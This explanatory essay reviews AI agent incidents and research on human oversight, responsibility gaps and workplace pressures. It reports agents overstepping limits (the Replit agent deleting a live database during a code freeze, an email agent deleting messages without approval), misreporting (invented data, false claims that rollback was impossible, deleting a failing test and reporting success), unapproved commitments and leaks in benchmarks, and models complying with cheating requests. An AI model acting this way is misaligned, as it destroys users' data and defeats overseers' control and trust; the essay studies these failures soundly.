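Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He was "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the project day by day. On 12 July, Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports.

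He then discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeated this instruction many times, eleven of them in capital letters. The agent had run destructive commands after some of its database queries returned no results. When Lemkin asked why, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A language model can produce a plausible explanation like this whether or not it describes the actual cause.

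The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes. But the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would challenge a statement like that in the future.

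The failure depended heavily on how Replit had set up the agent. The app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent's experiments ran on real records. The code freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation, and no permission setting enforced it. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent broke another one seconds later.

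Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. The agent can still delete a table from the development database, and publishing the app would apply that change to the live one, but Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that the planning mode was a true code freeze.

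### An instruction lost in an inbox

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with an OpenClaw agent connected to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explaining that her real inbox was large enough to trigger "compaction", in which the scaffold summarises older history. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

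The agent began deleting emails, and Yue's commands from her phone failed to stop it, so she had to run to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes. The agent then apologised and wrote a rule into its memory requiring explicit approval before it acted. But that rule was still only text, which the model could fail to follow. If the agent had lacked permission to delete anything, Yue would have lost no emails even if the summary dropped her instruction.

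Wang and colleagues argue that users need more controls of this kind, between delegating everything and switching the agent off. In the incidents they examine, people often regained control only by acting outside the conversation. For example, neighbours called the police to unplug an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was away. A rule stated in the conversation is less binding than it looks, because the agent weighs it against its other instructions. Even a boundary enforced outside the conversation can fail if the agent inherits permission to cross it, as Amazon's Kiro agent did from an engineer.

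### Whether the deployment or the model explains the failure

Wang and colleagues' central finding is that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on the deployment configuration as well as the model. The configuration includes how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse the result. The Replit case supports this finding, because although the agent that broke the freeze was unreliable, the same commands would have destroyed only test data if the live database had been separate.

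Wang and colleagues go further in their conclusion, saying that the configuration determines these things "rather than the model". Their evidence doesn't support that, because they did not compare different models in the same configuration. A model that had obeyed the freeze would have left Lemkin's data alone under either arrangement. Thaman also found large differences in reward hacking between models given the same tasks. Wang and colleagues propose a better test but have not run it. It would vary the configuration while keeping the model and the task the same, and check whether a user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

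The counts can't settle the question either, because they reflect which failures became public. Journalists are more likely to cover a deleted database than misfiled invoices, and failures that companies caught internally rarely appear. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how common each failure is. But they also write that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure "rather than whether" one occurs. A collection of only failures can't show this, since it leaves out every deployment in which a person caught the mistake in time.

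The low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents also involve different kinds of technology. Many of the low-autonomy incidents concern chatbots, voice assistants and image generators, most of which would not count as agents under a definition that requires several steps and the use of tools. Playground AI, for example, is an image generator and could not have made a purchase under any settings. The high-autonomy incidents also fall mostly in the later years, when models were more capable and companies were selling different products. Finally, the high-autonomy group combines users who approved a plan in advance, and so had a chance to prevent the failure, with users who saw only a summary afterwards.

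Records are sometimes wrong about what people could undo. Wang and colleagues write that Yue's agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete emails. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Neither error changes the basic account of what the agent did, but both matter because reversibility is one of the main things the study tries to compare.

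### The argument against fully autonomous agents

If the danger grows as people hand over more control, one response is to stop before handing over all of it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

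Mitchell and colleagues argue that people give up some control at each level of autonomy and, at the last, the means of getting it back. Below the top level, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code and might find a way around the block. The researchers considered how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, would change as autonomy rose. They found that some benefits, such as more useful assistance, grow with autonomy, but they found no clear benefit that required full autonomy. As a warning, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error.

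They also answer the possible objection that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that autonomy worsens risks present at every level, including inaccuracy, inconsistency and misplaced trust. All 12 failure modes in the incidents collected by Wang and colleagues also occur at low autonomy, but this is compatible with the argument, because a failure mode can occur at both levels and still do more damage at one of them. Wang and colleagues also warn that the overlap is partly a result of their method, since they derived the categories from a collection made up mostly of low-autonomy incidents. "No timely intervention" is concentrated at high autonomy, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' argument, although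 the counts can't prove it.

The incidents show that a ban on full autonomy would leave out some of the worst harms, which involved chatbots that could only talk. A Meta chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address, and he died while trying to get there. Operator, which worked through a web browser, seems to belong at the level below full autonomy, which Mitchell and colleagues would permit with suitable human control. They wrote in February 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously, but Operator bought the eggs delivered to Fowler at about the same time.

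It is also unclear which agents the ban would cover. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet coding agents routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale unless their constraints count. Lemkin's agent had a written constraint, repeated in capital letters, but could ignore it. A workable ban would have to specify whether a written instruction is enough or whether the agent must be technically unable to violate it, as Replit's agent now is with the live database.

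## Human oversight as work, and who takes the blame

A technical limit such as Replit's stops only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. For everything else, companies rely on human oversight, the work people do to direct, watch, correct and stop an agent. A deployer can easily write "a human reviews it" into a procedure without giving anyone enough time to review. If the reviewer then misses something, they are the easiest person to blame.

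### How a check weakens

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research group leader who has an agent manage her email. It drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. Say it handles 40, and she needs two minutes to read each message, remember who the sender is and judge the reply. Checking an hour of the agent's work would take 80 minutes, so she would have to skim.

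Skimming an agent's work is a poor check when the output is hard to judge. A polite refusal of an invitation looks fine unless the researcher reviewing it remembers that the person who invited her funds her laboratory. To find the mistake, she would need to do much of the thinking she had delegated.

But most of what she skims is fine, and after a few weeks without a mistake she pays less attention. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites research that found the same thing in pilots. Their awareness generally fell as automation increased, even though automation was supposed to free them to think about more important decisions. The standard term for relying too much on a system's output is *automation bias* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). A good record is some reason to check an agent less, but as Lasser-Chere and colleagues point out, it is poor evidence of what the agent will do in new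 conditions. For example, the email agent might get its first message from a lawyer after a thousand from students.

Approval eventually becomes a habit. If the scaffold asks a reviewer for permission before every reply and she has said yes several hundred times, she may click before she reads. The record looks the same whether or not she read the reply. Adding more requests for approval can make this worse, because the routine ones take attention away from the few that matter.

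### What 17 developers do

Software developers should be better at overseeing agents than most people, since they understand the tools and can read the output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. People at other companies were reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition. Thirteen of the 17 developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily.

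The developers described four forms of oversight. The first is control before the task, through settings and standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. A third had little say because a different team had set up the agent and probably chosen the model.

They also planned jobs with the agent. They split the work into small pieces, questioned the agent's proposals and sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves. One explained that a rough plan isn't enough because, if you ask for a route from X to Y with a break at T, the agent adds the stop but doesn't ask how long the break should last.

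Most of the developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and soon finished. Stepping in didn't always help. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course would not recover, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

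The developers talked most about the fourth form, reviewing the finished work. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, but another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code. One developer who wanted to make a tiny change, such as a different font size, spent quite a while working out how the program was built. Whenever developers asked the agent to fix something, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed other parts.

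The developers took shortcuts to save time. Many checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

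Relying on tests is the most worrying of these shortcuts, because agents can tamper with tests. The agent in Zhang's study that deleted a failing test and reported success would have passed this check. One of the developers said that people could ignore the code only if they took full responsibility for the tests. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but their agreement is weak reassurance if both run on similar models.

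The researchers at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping, then decided they were imperfect but necessary. The interviews can't settle whether the shortcuts were risky, because nobody counted the errors that got through.

Seventeen interviews can show that these practices exist and why people adopt them, but not how common they are among developers. The four forms also come partly from the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a task. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble, which is plausible, since even experts with generous budgets and small tasks didn't check everything. But the shortcuts may not carry over to other jobs, since an accounts clerk can read an invoice far more easily than a developer can read someone else's program.

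### Permitted steps that lead to an unauthorised result

Someone who checks every action carefully can still miss a harm that builds up across many of them. For example, a journalist might write to the research leader's agent several times in a month and learn from its replies whom she is meeting in Basel, which student has changed projects and when the laboratory will close for a delivery. She would have approved each reply as ordinary office information, but together they reveal a project she wanted to keep secret.

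The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) explains this as a mismatch between three levels. People authorise a task, permission settings control individual operations, and the harm lies in the outcome. A record might show that a user approved 47 operations without showing what outcome they were leading to. Huang uses the Replit deletion as an example, but an outage at Amazon fits better, because the commands that deleted the Replit database broke an explicit freeze. At Amazon, engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding. It decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, a repair nobody had authorised it to choose, and this took services down for 13 hours.

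Baum and colleagues argue that neither usual kind of review solves the problem. If the research leader approves every reply, she loses the benefit of having an agent. If she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she may not see the leak until the journalist has published. They propose that she do more of the work in advance by writing down the rules and values the agent should follow and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. For example, she could require it to refer to her any question about who is working on what. During the work, she would step in mainly when one of those conditions is met. Afterwards, she would inspect what the agent did and revise the rules.

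This is a philosophical proposal, and its success depends on how well she anticipates trouble. A rule about staffing questions would not have covered the delivery date. Huang describes a stricter idea from Google DeepMind, delegating a task only if software can verify the outcome. That could work for a program with good tests, but it is hard to see how software could verify that no reader will guess a secret.

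### Flight 447 and the moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the technology's reputation, but damages their own.

Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France. The plane's computers normally prevented pilots from causing a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. During the flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, and the two junior pilots in the cockpit had to fly the plane without stall protection.

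One of the pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The other pushed it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

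The French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced this plane's.

Elish argues that the rules also pushed blame toward the pilots. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot can therefore hand a plane in trouble to unprepared pilots and still count as working correctly, which leaves only the pilots to blame. The two junior pilots had spent most of their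 careers monitoring automated planes, so they had little practice flying by hand.

The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to correct it and that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects to explanations that end with the pilots and ignore the designers, managers and regulators who put them in that position.

Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents, so it cannot show how often people blame operators for a system's failures, and she describes one case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer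 at fault. Elish concludes that people are more likely to blame the operator straight after a highly publicised accident, and that blame also depends on how much the operator could see and do.

Agents can easily put workers in a position where they take the blame for mistakes they had little chance to catch. A company could tell a clerk to approve 40 of an agent's payments an hour, then discipline the clerk for the one that turned out to be fraudulent. The record would show the clerk's name but not that of the manager who set the pace. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) raises the same concern about supervisors of rescue drone swarms, who may remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt.

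### Four responsibility gaps

If the clerk doesn't deserve the blame, it may be hard to find anyone who does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term covers four separate problems. All four could arise in a city council that buys an agent from a contractor to decide housing-benefit claims. For example, the agent might misread an old letter from a landlord, conclude that a family has moved out and refuse their claim.

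In a *culpability gap*, something has gone wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The company that built the model had never heard of the council, the contractor had tested the agent on hundreds of ordinary claims, and the caseworker never saw the letter. The family has lost its benefit and may have nobody it can fairly blame.

The family may mainly want to know why it happened. If the caseworker can only say that the system refused the claim, there is a *moral accountability gap*, because people can no longer explain to one another their part in a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient.

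Officials also have a duty to explain themselves to the public, for instance before elected councillors or a court. If the contractor keeps the agent's instructions secret, the councillors cannot find out what rule it applied, and this creates a *public accountability gap*. In several American states, contractors similarly could not or would not explain failures in the software that allocated welfare benefits. Such software also transfers discretion from caseworkers, who meet the claimants, to programmers whom the public never sees.

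An *active responsibility gap* exists before anyone is harmed. People who build or use a system may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, the contractor's engineers might work hard to make decisions faster while believing that wrongful refusals are the council's responsibility.

A remedy for one gap may not help with another. For example, a readable record of the agent's steps would help the caseworker explain the refusal, but it would not make the engineers care about the next refusal.

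Philosophers disagree about how serious the culpability gap is. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, thought that society had to choose between using machines that learn and holding people responsible for what those machines do. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied that bridges sometimes collapse when nobody is to blame, and that people accept this if the builders took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. That is true of some failures but not of others. For example, engineers were already taking the precaution of separating test data from live data long before Replit's agent deleted a database.

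Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that public bodies lose track of responsibility because of how people designed the technology and the institution, and that AI does not make this inevitable. They want it to be obvious that a design which allows this is negligent. In the housing example, somebody at the council signed a contract that let the contractor keep the instructions secret, and somebody decided that refusals could go out before a caseworker had seen the documents. Those decisions are easier to judge than the agent's reading of one letter. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes to replace it with two, one about knowledge and one about control.

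### The dispute over Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and public benefits. *Article 14*, as currently published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

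None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. High-risk systems that public authorities have by then must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready.

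*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that legislators have not properly examined whether human oversight provides the protection they expect. Many laws allow governments to use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. If people can't provide that protection, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and leaves the original problem in place. The council could answer every complaint by saying that a caseworker reviews each refusal, even if the caseworker has only 30 seconds to do it. The paper was written before language-model agents came into wide use. An agent that takes dozens of actions for each claim gives the caseworker even more to check.

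The best defence of Article 14 is that it requires oversight to be effective. A provider whose agent works too fast for anyone to supervise does not meet that standard by nominally putting a person in charge. The article also makes the provider responsible for designing the system so that people can oversee it, so a caseworker who missed an error because the screen hid it would have grounds to blame the provider. Some of its requirements are concrete and useful, such as a working stop command, which Summer Yue lacked. Without any such rule, a deployer could use an agent with no human oversight at all.

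The article's weakness is how it describes effectiveness. Huang notes that it never specifies whether people should oversee individual operations or the outcome. On automation bias, it requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency. That awareness doesn't give a caseworker with 30 seconds per claim any more time to review it.

Regulators could test whether oversight works by asking deployers to plant known errors among an agent's decisions and count how many the staff catch at their normal pace. If a council had to publish the result before using the agent, it could no longer claim without evidence that a caseworker is a safeguard. This would answer much of Green's criticism while keeping the requirement for human oversight.

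### Holding the people who configure agents responsible

If reviewers cannot catch everything, another option is to place more responsibility on the people who decide beforehand what an agent may do. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's rules should be answerable for its actions, even when not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. In the case of the leaked project, the research leader would owe her colleagues an explanation and could not simply say that the agent did it. This obligation is moral and doesn't by itself require her to pay damages.

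Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss plans to extend strict liability, under which victims receive compensation without proving fault, and product liability, which applies to defective goods. Either could help the family that lost its housing benefit, even if nobody was culpable. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that new legal rules are not enough unless people's habits change too. A contractor might treat compensation as a business expense and still never tell anyone why its agent refused the claim.

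It is also hard to say who configured an agent. The research leader writes her own rules, but in a company one team may choose the model, another set the permissions and a third write the instructions, all within a scaffold that an outside developer built. A law that made the user liable for everything would only move the moral crumple zone from the person who approves an action to the person who requests it.

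Baum and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing between failures to specify the right rules, to translate them for the agent, to make it comply, and to inspect the results. Who may be responsible depends on which failure occurred. A contract could divide responsibility in a similar way by making each party liable for the settings it controls. Yue would then be liable for what she asked the agent to do, and the scaffold's developer for losing her instruction to wait for approval.

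## How workplace roles, incentives and pressure shape what agents do

A contract that divides responsibility for an agent works only if the people who sign it know who makes which decisions. Suppose a property company uses an agent to answer tenants' repair requests. If nobody has settled who approves repairs, the agent may promise a new boiler that the company then refuses to pay for. If managers judge the agent by how many requests it closes, it may close them before anyone has fixed anything. And if the staff who used to diagnose faults have left that work to the agent for two years, they may no longer notice its mistakes. In each case the tenant goes without heating, and a better model might not have helped.

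### Answering for a decision that someone else made

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The bankers used software that approved or refused loans, and their job was to tell customers the decision. One banker said that customers never ask the system why it refused them: "they're asking me". Another could not explain why only one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan. Two described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem. The bankers thought these circumstances should count, but the system gave them few ways to record an exception.

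Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for decisions a system now makes. It resembles a moral crumple zone, but the bankers deal with it in routine conversations, not only after an accident.

Authority can also shift without any formal change. A recruiting director's team still officially makes the decision, but the director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The doctors in the study, by contrast, overrode their software as a normal part of the job.

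None of these systems was a language-model agent, and 16 interviews cannot show how common the problem is. Agents add a difficulty because they can make a decision that belongs to someone else and act on it before that person finds out.

### A day's work in a simulated organisation

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their role by giving them a job for a day. The agent starts with a name, a position and a folder of documents such as the company handbook. Work arrives by email, chat and calendar. The benchmark has 100 tasks across 60 occupations, with 482 simulated colleagues. A language model plays each colleague, who has a role, some authority and goals that may conflict with the agent's.

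The simulated colleagues act only when the agent does something that reaches them or when a script triggers them. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 seconds of simulated time, so a fast model has no advantage in meeting deadlines. Software discards any run in which the scripted events did not happen as written. The language model that plays the colleagues also grades the remaining runs on 566 checks, each describing something the agent must or must not do.

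A check is *technical* if the agent can pass it alone with the materials it has, and *organisational* if the right action depends on the agent's relationship to other people. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The technical work of updating the listings is easy. It is harder to wait for the sales manager to agree before offering an advertiser a replacement slot. The best agent, which used OpenAI's Astra 6.2, did this task three times. It passed every check once and made an unapproved offer the other two times. In one of those two attempts, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

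Across eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. Barres and colleagues also recruited 54 professionals to do some of the workdays. On the 22 tasks that had both kinds of check, agents passed every technical check on about 89% of workdays and every organisational check on 44%, compared with 53% and 28% for the professionals. The agents' lead disappears on some individual checks, for which the results cover 27 tasks.

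| Kind of check | People | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organisational, apart from discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

Discretion and fairness covers keeping confidences, raising concerns privately and not prejudging people. The average agent did not clearly outperform people here, but the best agent did. The most common failure was to reveal a secret while refusing to share it. For example, an agent that tells a colleague it can't discuss when Priya is leaving has revealed that she is leaving.

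The comparison favours the agents. The participants were new to the company and worked on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, so their scores are a lower bound on what they could achieve. An AI assistant helped them on 126 of the 186 workdays compared.

The gap between technical and organisational checks is partly a result of the design. Barres and colleagues deliberately made the technical work easy and the organisational side difficult, and they kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. The gap therefore doesn't prove that organisational work is harder in general, but it does show that an agent can do the paperwork well and still promise or disclose something it shouldn't.

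A successful trial is also weak evidence that an agent will behave correctly the next time. The best agent solved 84% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 50% in all three. Letting the models reason for longer led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to avoid something forbidden.

Using a second model as a reviewer may not help much either. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read the records of 446 workdays, without seeing the checks, and judge whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. In the television task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 noticed the unapproved offer but wrote that the director had the right to schedule the slot. The advertiser's contract in the agent's files showed otherwise. A company that cares about such a rule should put it in the reviewer's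 instructions too, or require the sales manager's approval before the agent can send an offer.

### Pressure from supervisors, peers and memory

The agent in the television task overstepped although nobody had told it to. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the people and agents around an agent encourage unsafe behaviour. It draws on organisational behaviour, the study of how people act at work, particularly research into employees who harm their employer through theft, sabotage or poor work.

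The researchers gave six models the same 210 tasks under 16 sets of conditions. They varied the supervisor's messages, the messages from peer agents and the contents of the agent's long-term memory, each of which could be protective, neutral or harmful. A protective supervisor supported the agent and reinforced approval rules, while a harmful one demanded immediate progress and told it to act before getting approval. Harmful peers presented shortcuts as efficient. Harmful memories contained resentment towards the organisation or examples of acting first and checking later.

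The table shows by how many percentage points unsafe behaviour rose when one condition changed from protective to harmful and the other two stayed neutral.

| Condition changed | Unauthorised disclosure | Destructive operations | Deficient work | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 46.8 | 45.9 | 34.7 | 42.7 |
| Peers | 21.4 | 47.5 | 34.1 | 39.8 |
| Memory | 36.8 | 36.6 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

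All six models moved in the same direction. With every condition neutral, 26.7% of runs were unsafe. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of runs with no harmful condition and 60.1% with two, but 50.3% with all three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third harmful influence may be redundant or conflict with the others, but they did not establish the cause.

The harmful supervisor had a large effect, but that supervisor also asked outright for unsafe acts, such as disclosing restricted material, so the experiment measures obedience to bad orders as well as the effect of pressure. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the request the same and changing only the deadline or the supervisor's tone. The result still matters to a company whose managers can instruct an agent directly, because orders to skip an approval do occur in real offices. The newer models in CoworkerBench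 also sometimes gave in to a colleague who had no authority over the matter.

Wang and colleagues' incident reports could not show whether the deployment or the model explained a failure. In Luo and colleagues' Workerville results, both the conditions and the choice of model made a large difference. Changing the supervisor from neutral to harmful raised the unsafe rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 30.0% to 74.8%, and that of HY-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, from 12.9% to 21.4%.

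Good influences did not reliably cancel bad ones. When the supervisor was harmful, protective peers reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5.8 points overall, and did so in three of the six models. When the memory was harmful, adding both a supportive supervisor and protective peers raised unsafe behaviour by 14.5 points. This increase has no obvious explanation in human psychology, which is a reason to be careful about treating agents as employees.

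### How far agents resemble employees

Canhui Liu's *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls a group of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like people in an organization, agents divide up work, coordinate it and repeat routines. But people's behaviour at work also depends on trust, professional identity and moral responsibility, whereas agents' behaviour depends on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. A reviewer agent checks a document because its instructions and permissions lead it to, not to uphold the standards of a profession.

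Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, make a similar comparison between firms and systems of agents. A firm's incentives come from contracts, the visibility of the work and the balance of risk and reward, while those in a system of agents come from a reward function that the designers or deployers specify. The prospect of losing a job may stop an employee from following an improper order, but agents have no clear equivalent.

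Companies often label agents as managers, workers and reviewers, as in an organisation chart. Liu argues that this can backfire because of "contextual transaction cost", the burden of keeping information usable as it moves between agents. It is a weighted sum of six things: the time and text used, the number of handoffs, the detail lost in summaries, changes in meaning, the work of checking, and governance overhead. Adding agents is worthwhile only if the benefits of specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking outweigh this burden plus the extra computing and risk.

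In simulations and in runs with real models, Liu found that arrangements copied from human organisations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information. Arrangements with a shared record did better. A handoff can also omit who owns a decision. If a planning agent reads that the sales manager must approve every offer but leaves this out of its summary, the agent that writes to the advertiser won't have that information.

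### Targets that reward the wrong result

A badly chosen target can distort an agent's work, much as paying cuttermen by the yard distorted theirs in the coal mines that Trist studied. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola et al., 2026) gives two hypothetical examples. If a hospital rewards a diagnostic agent for the number of cases it completes, the agent may put off the difficult ones. If a factory rewards a quality-control agent for finding defects, the agent could mark every item as defective and halt production.

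Real software has behaved similarly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites ride-sharing algorithms that were meant to maximise profit and urged drivers to relocate, which created artificial shortages and raised fares. It also cites a rental pricing algorithm that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and engaged in unlawful price fixing. Passengers and tenants stood to pay more, though they had no say in the algorithms' targets.

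An underspecified goal may also tempt the person who sets it. In Köbis and colleagues' first experiment, 597 people each privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. Someone who always reported a six would earn 60 cents, compared with 35 on average for an honest person. One group reported the rolls themselves, and 95% were honest. The others delegated the reporting to software in one of three ways:

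- People who wrote an explicit rule for each possible roll asked for honest reports about 75% of the time.
- Among those who chose one of three sets of examples to train the software, about 50% chose the honest set.
- Only about 15% of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" chose full accuracy.

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "when the roll is two, report six" is plainly telling the machine to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out how to get it.

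The 15% figure calls for some caution because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest. A person who turned it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the number of settings cannot explain the whole effect.

The results were different when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they usually do with today's agents. When 390 people wrote such instructions for the die task, about 25% asked for some cheating by their own account, roughly the same share as among those who wrote rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about numerical targets and profit settings than about every loosely worded request.

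The larger difference was that the language models obeyed more often than people did. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned money by complying. The language models overwhelmingly complied. These were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rate may not hold for current models. Prohibitions reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, but a company would have to write a separate ban for every task.

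Employees can protect people outside a company by refusing to act improperly. If a manager tells an insurance clerk to close more claims, the clerk may still refuse to close one improperly. If the company gives the same target to an agent, claimants may lose that protection without anyone having decided to remove it.

### Losing the skill to check

Companies often keep a worker alongside an agent as a precaution. La Malfa and colleagues argue that agents that assist workers are not automatically safe, partly because the workers may gradually lose the ability to judge the agents' output.

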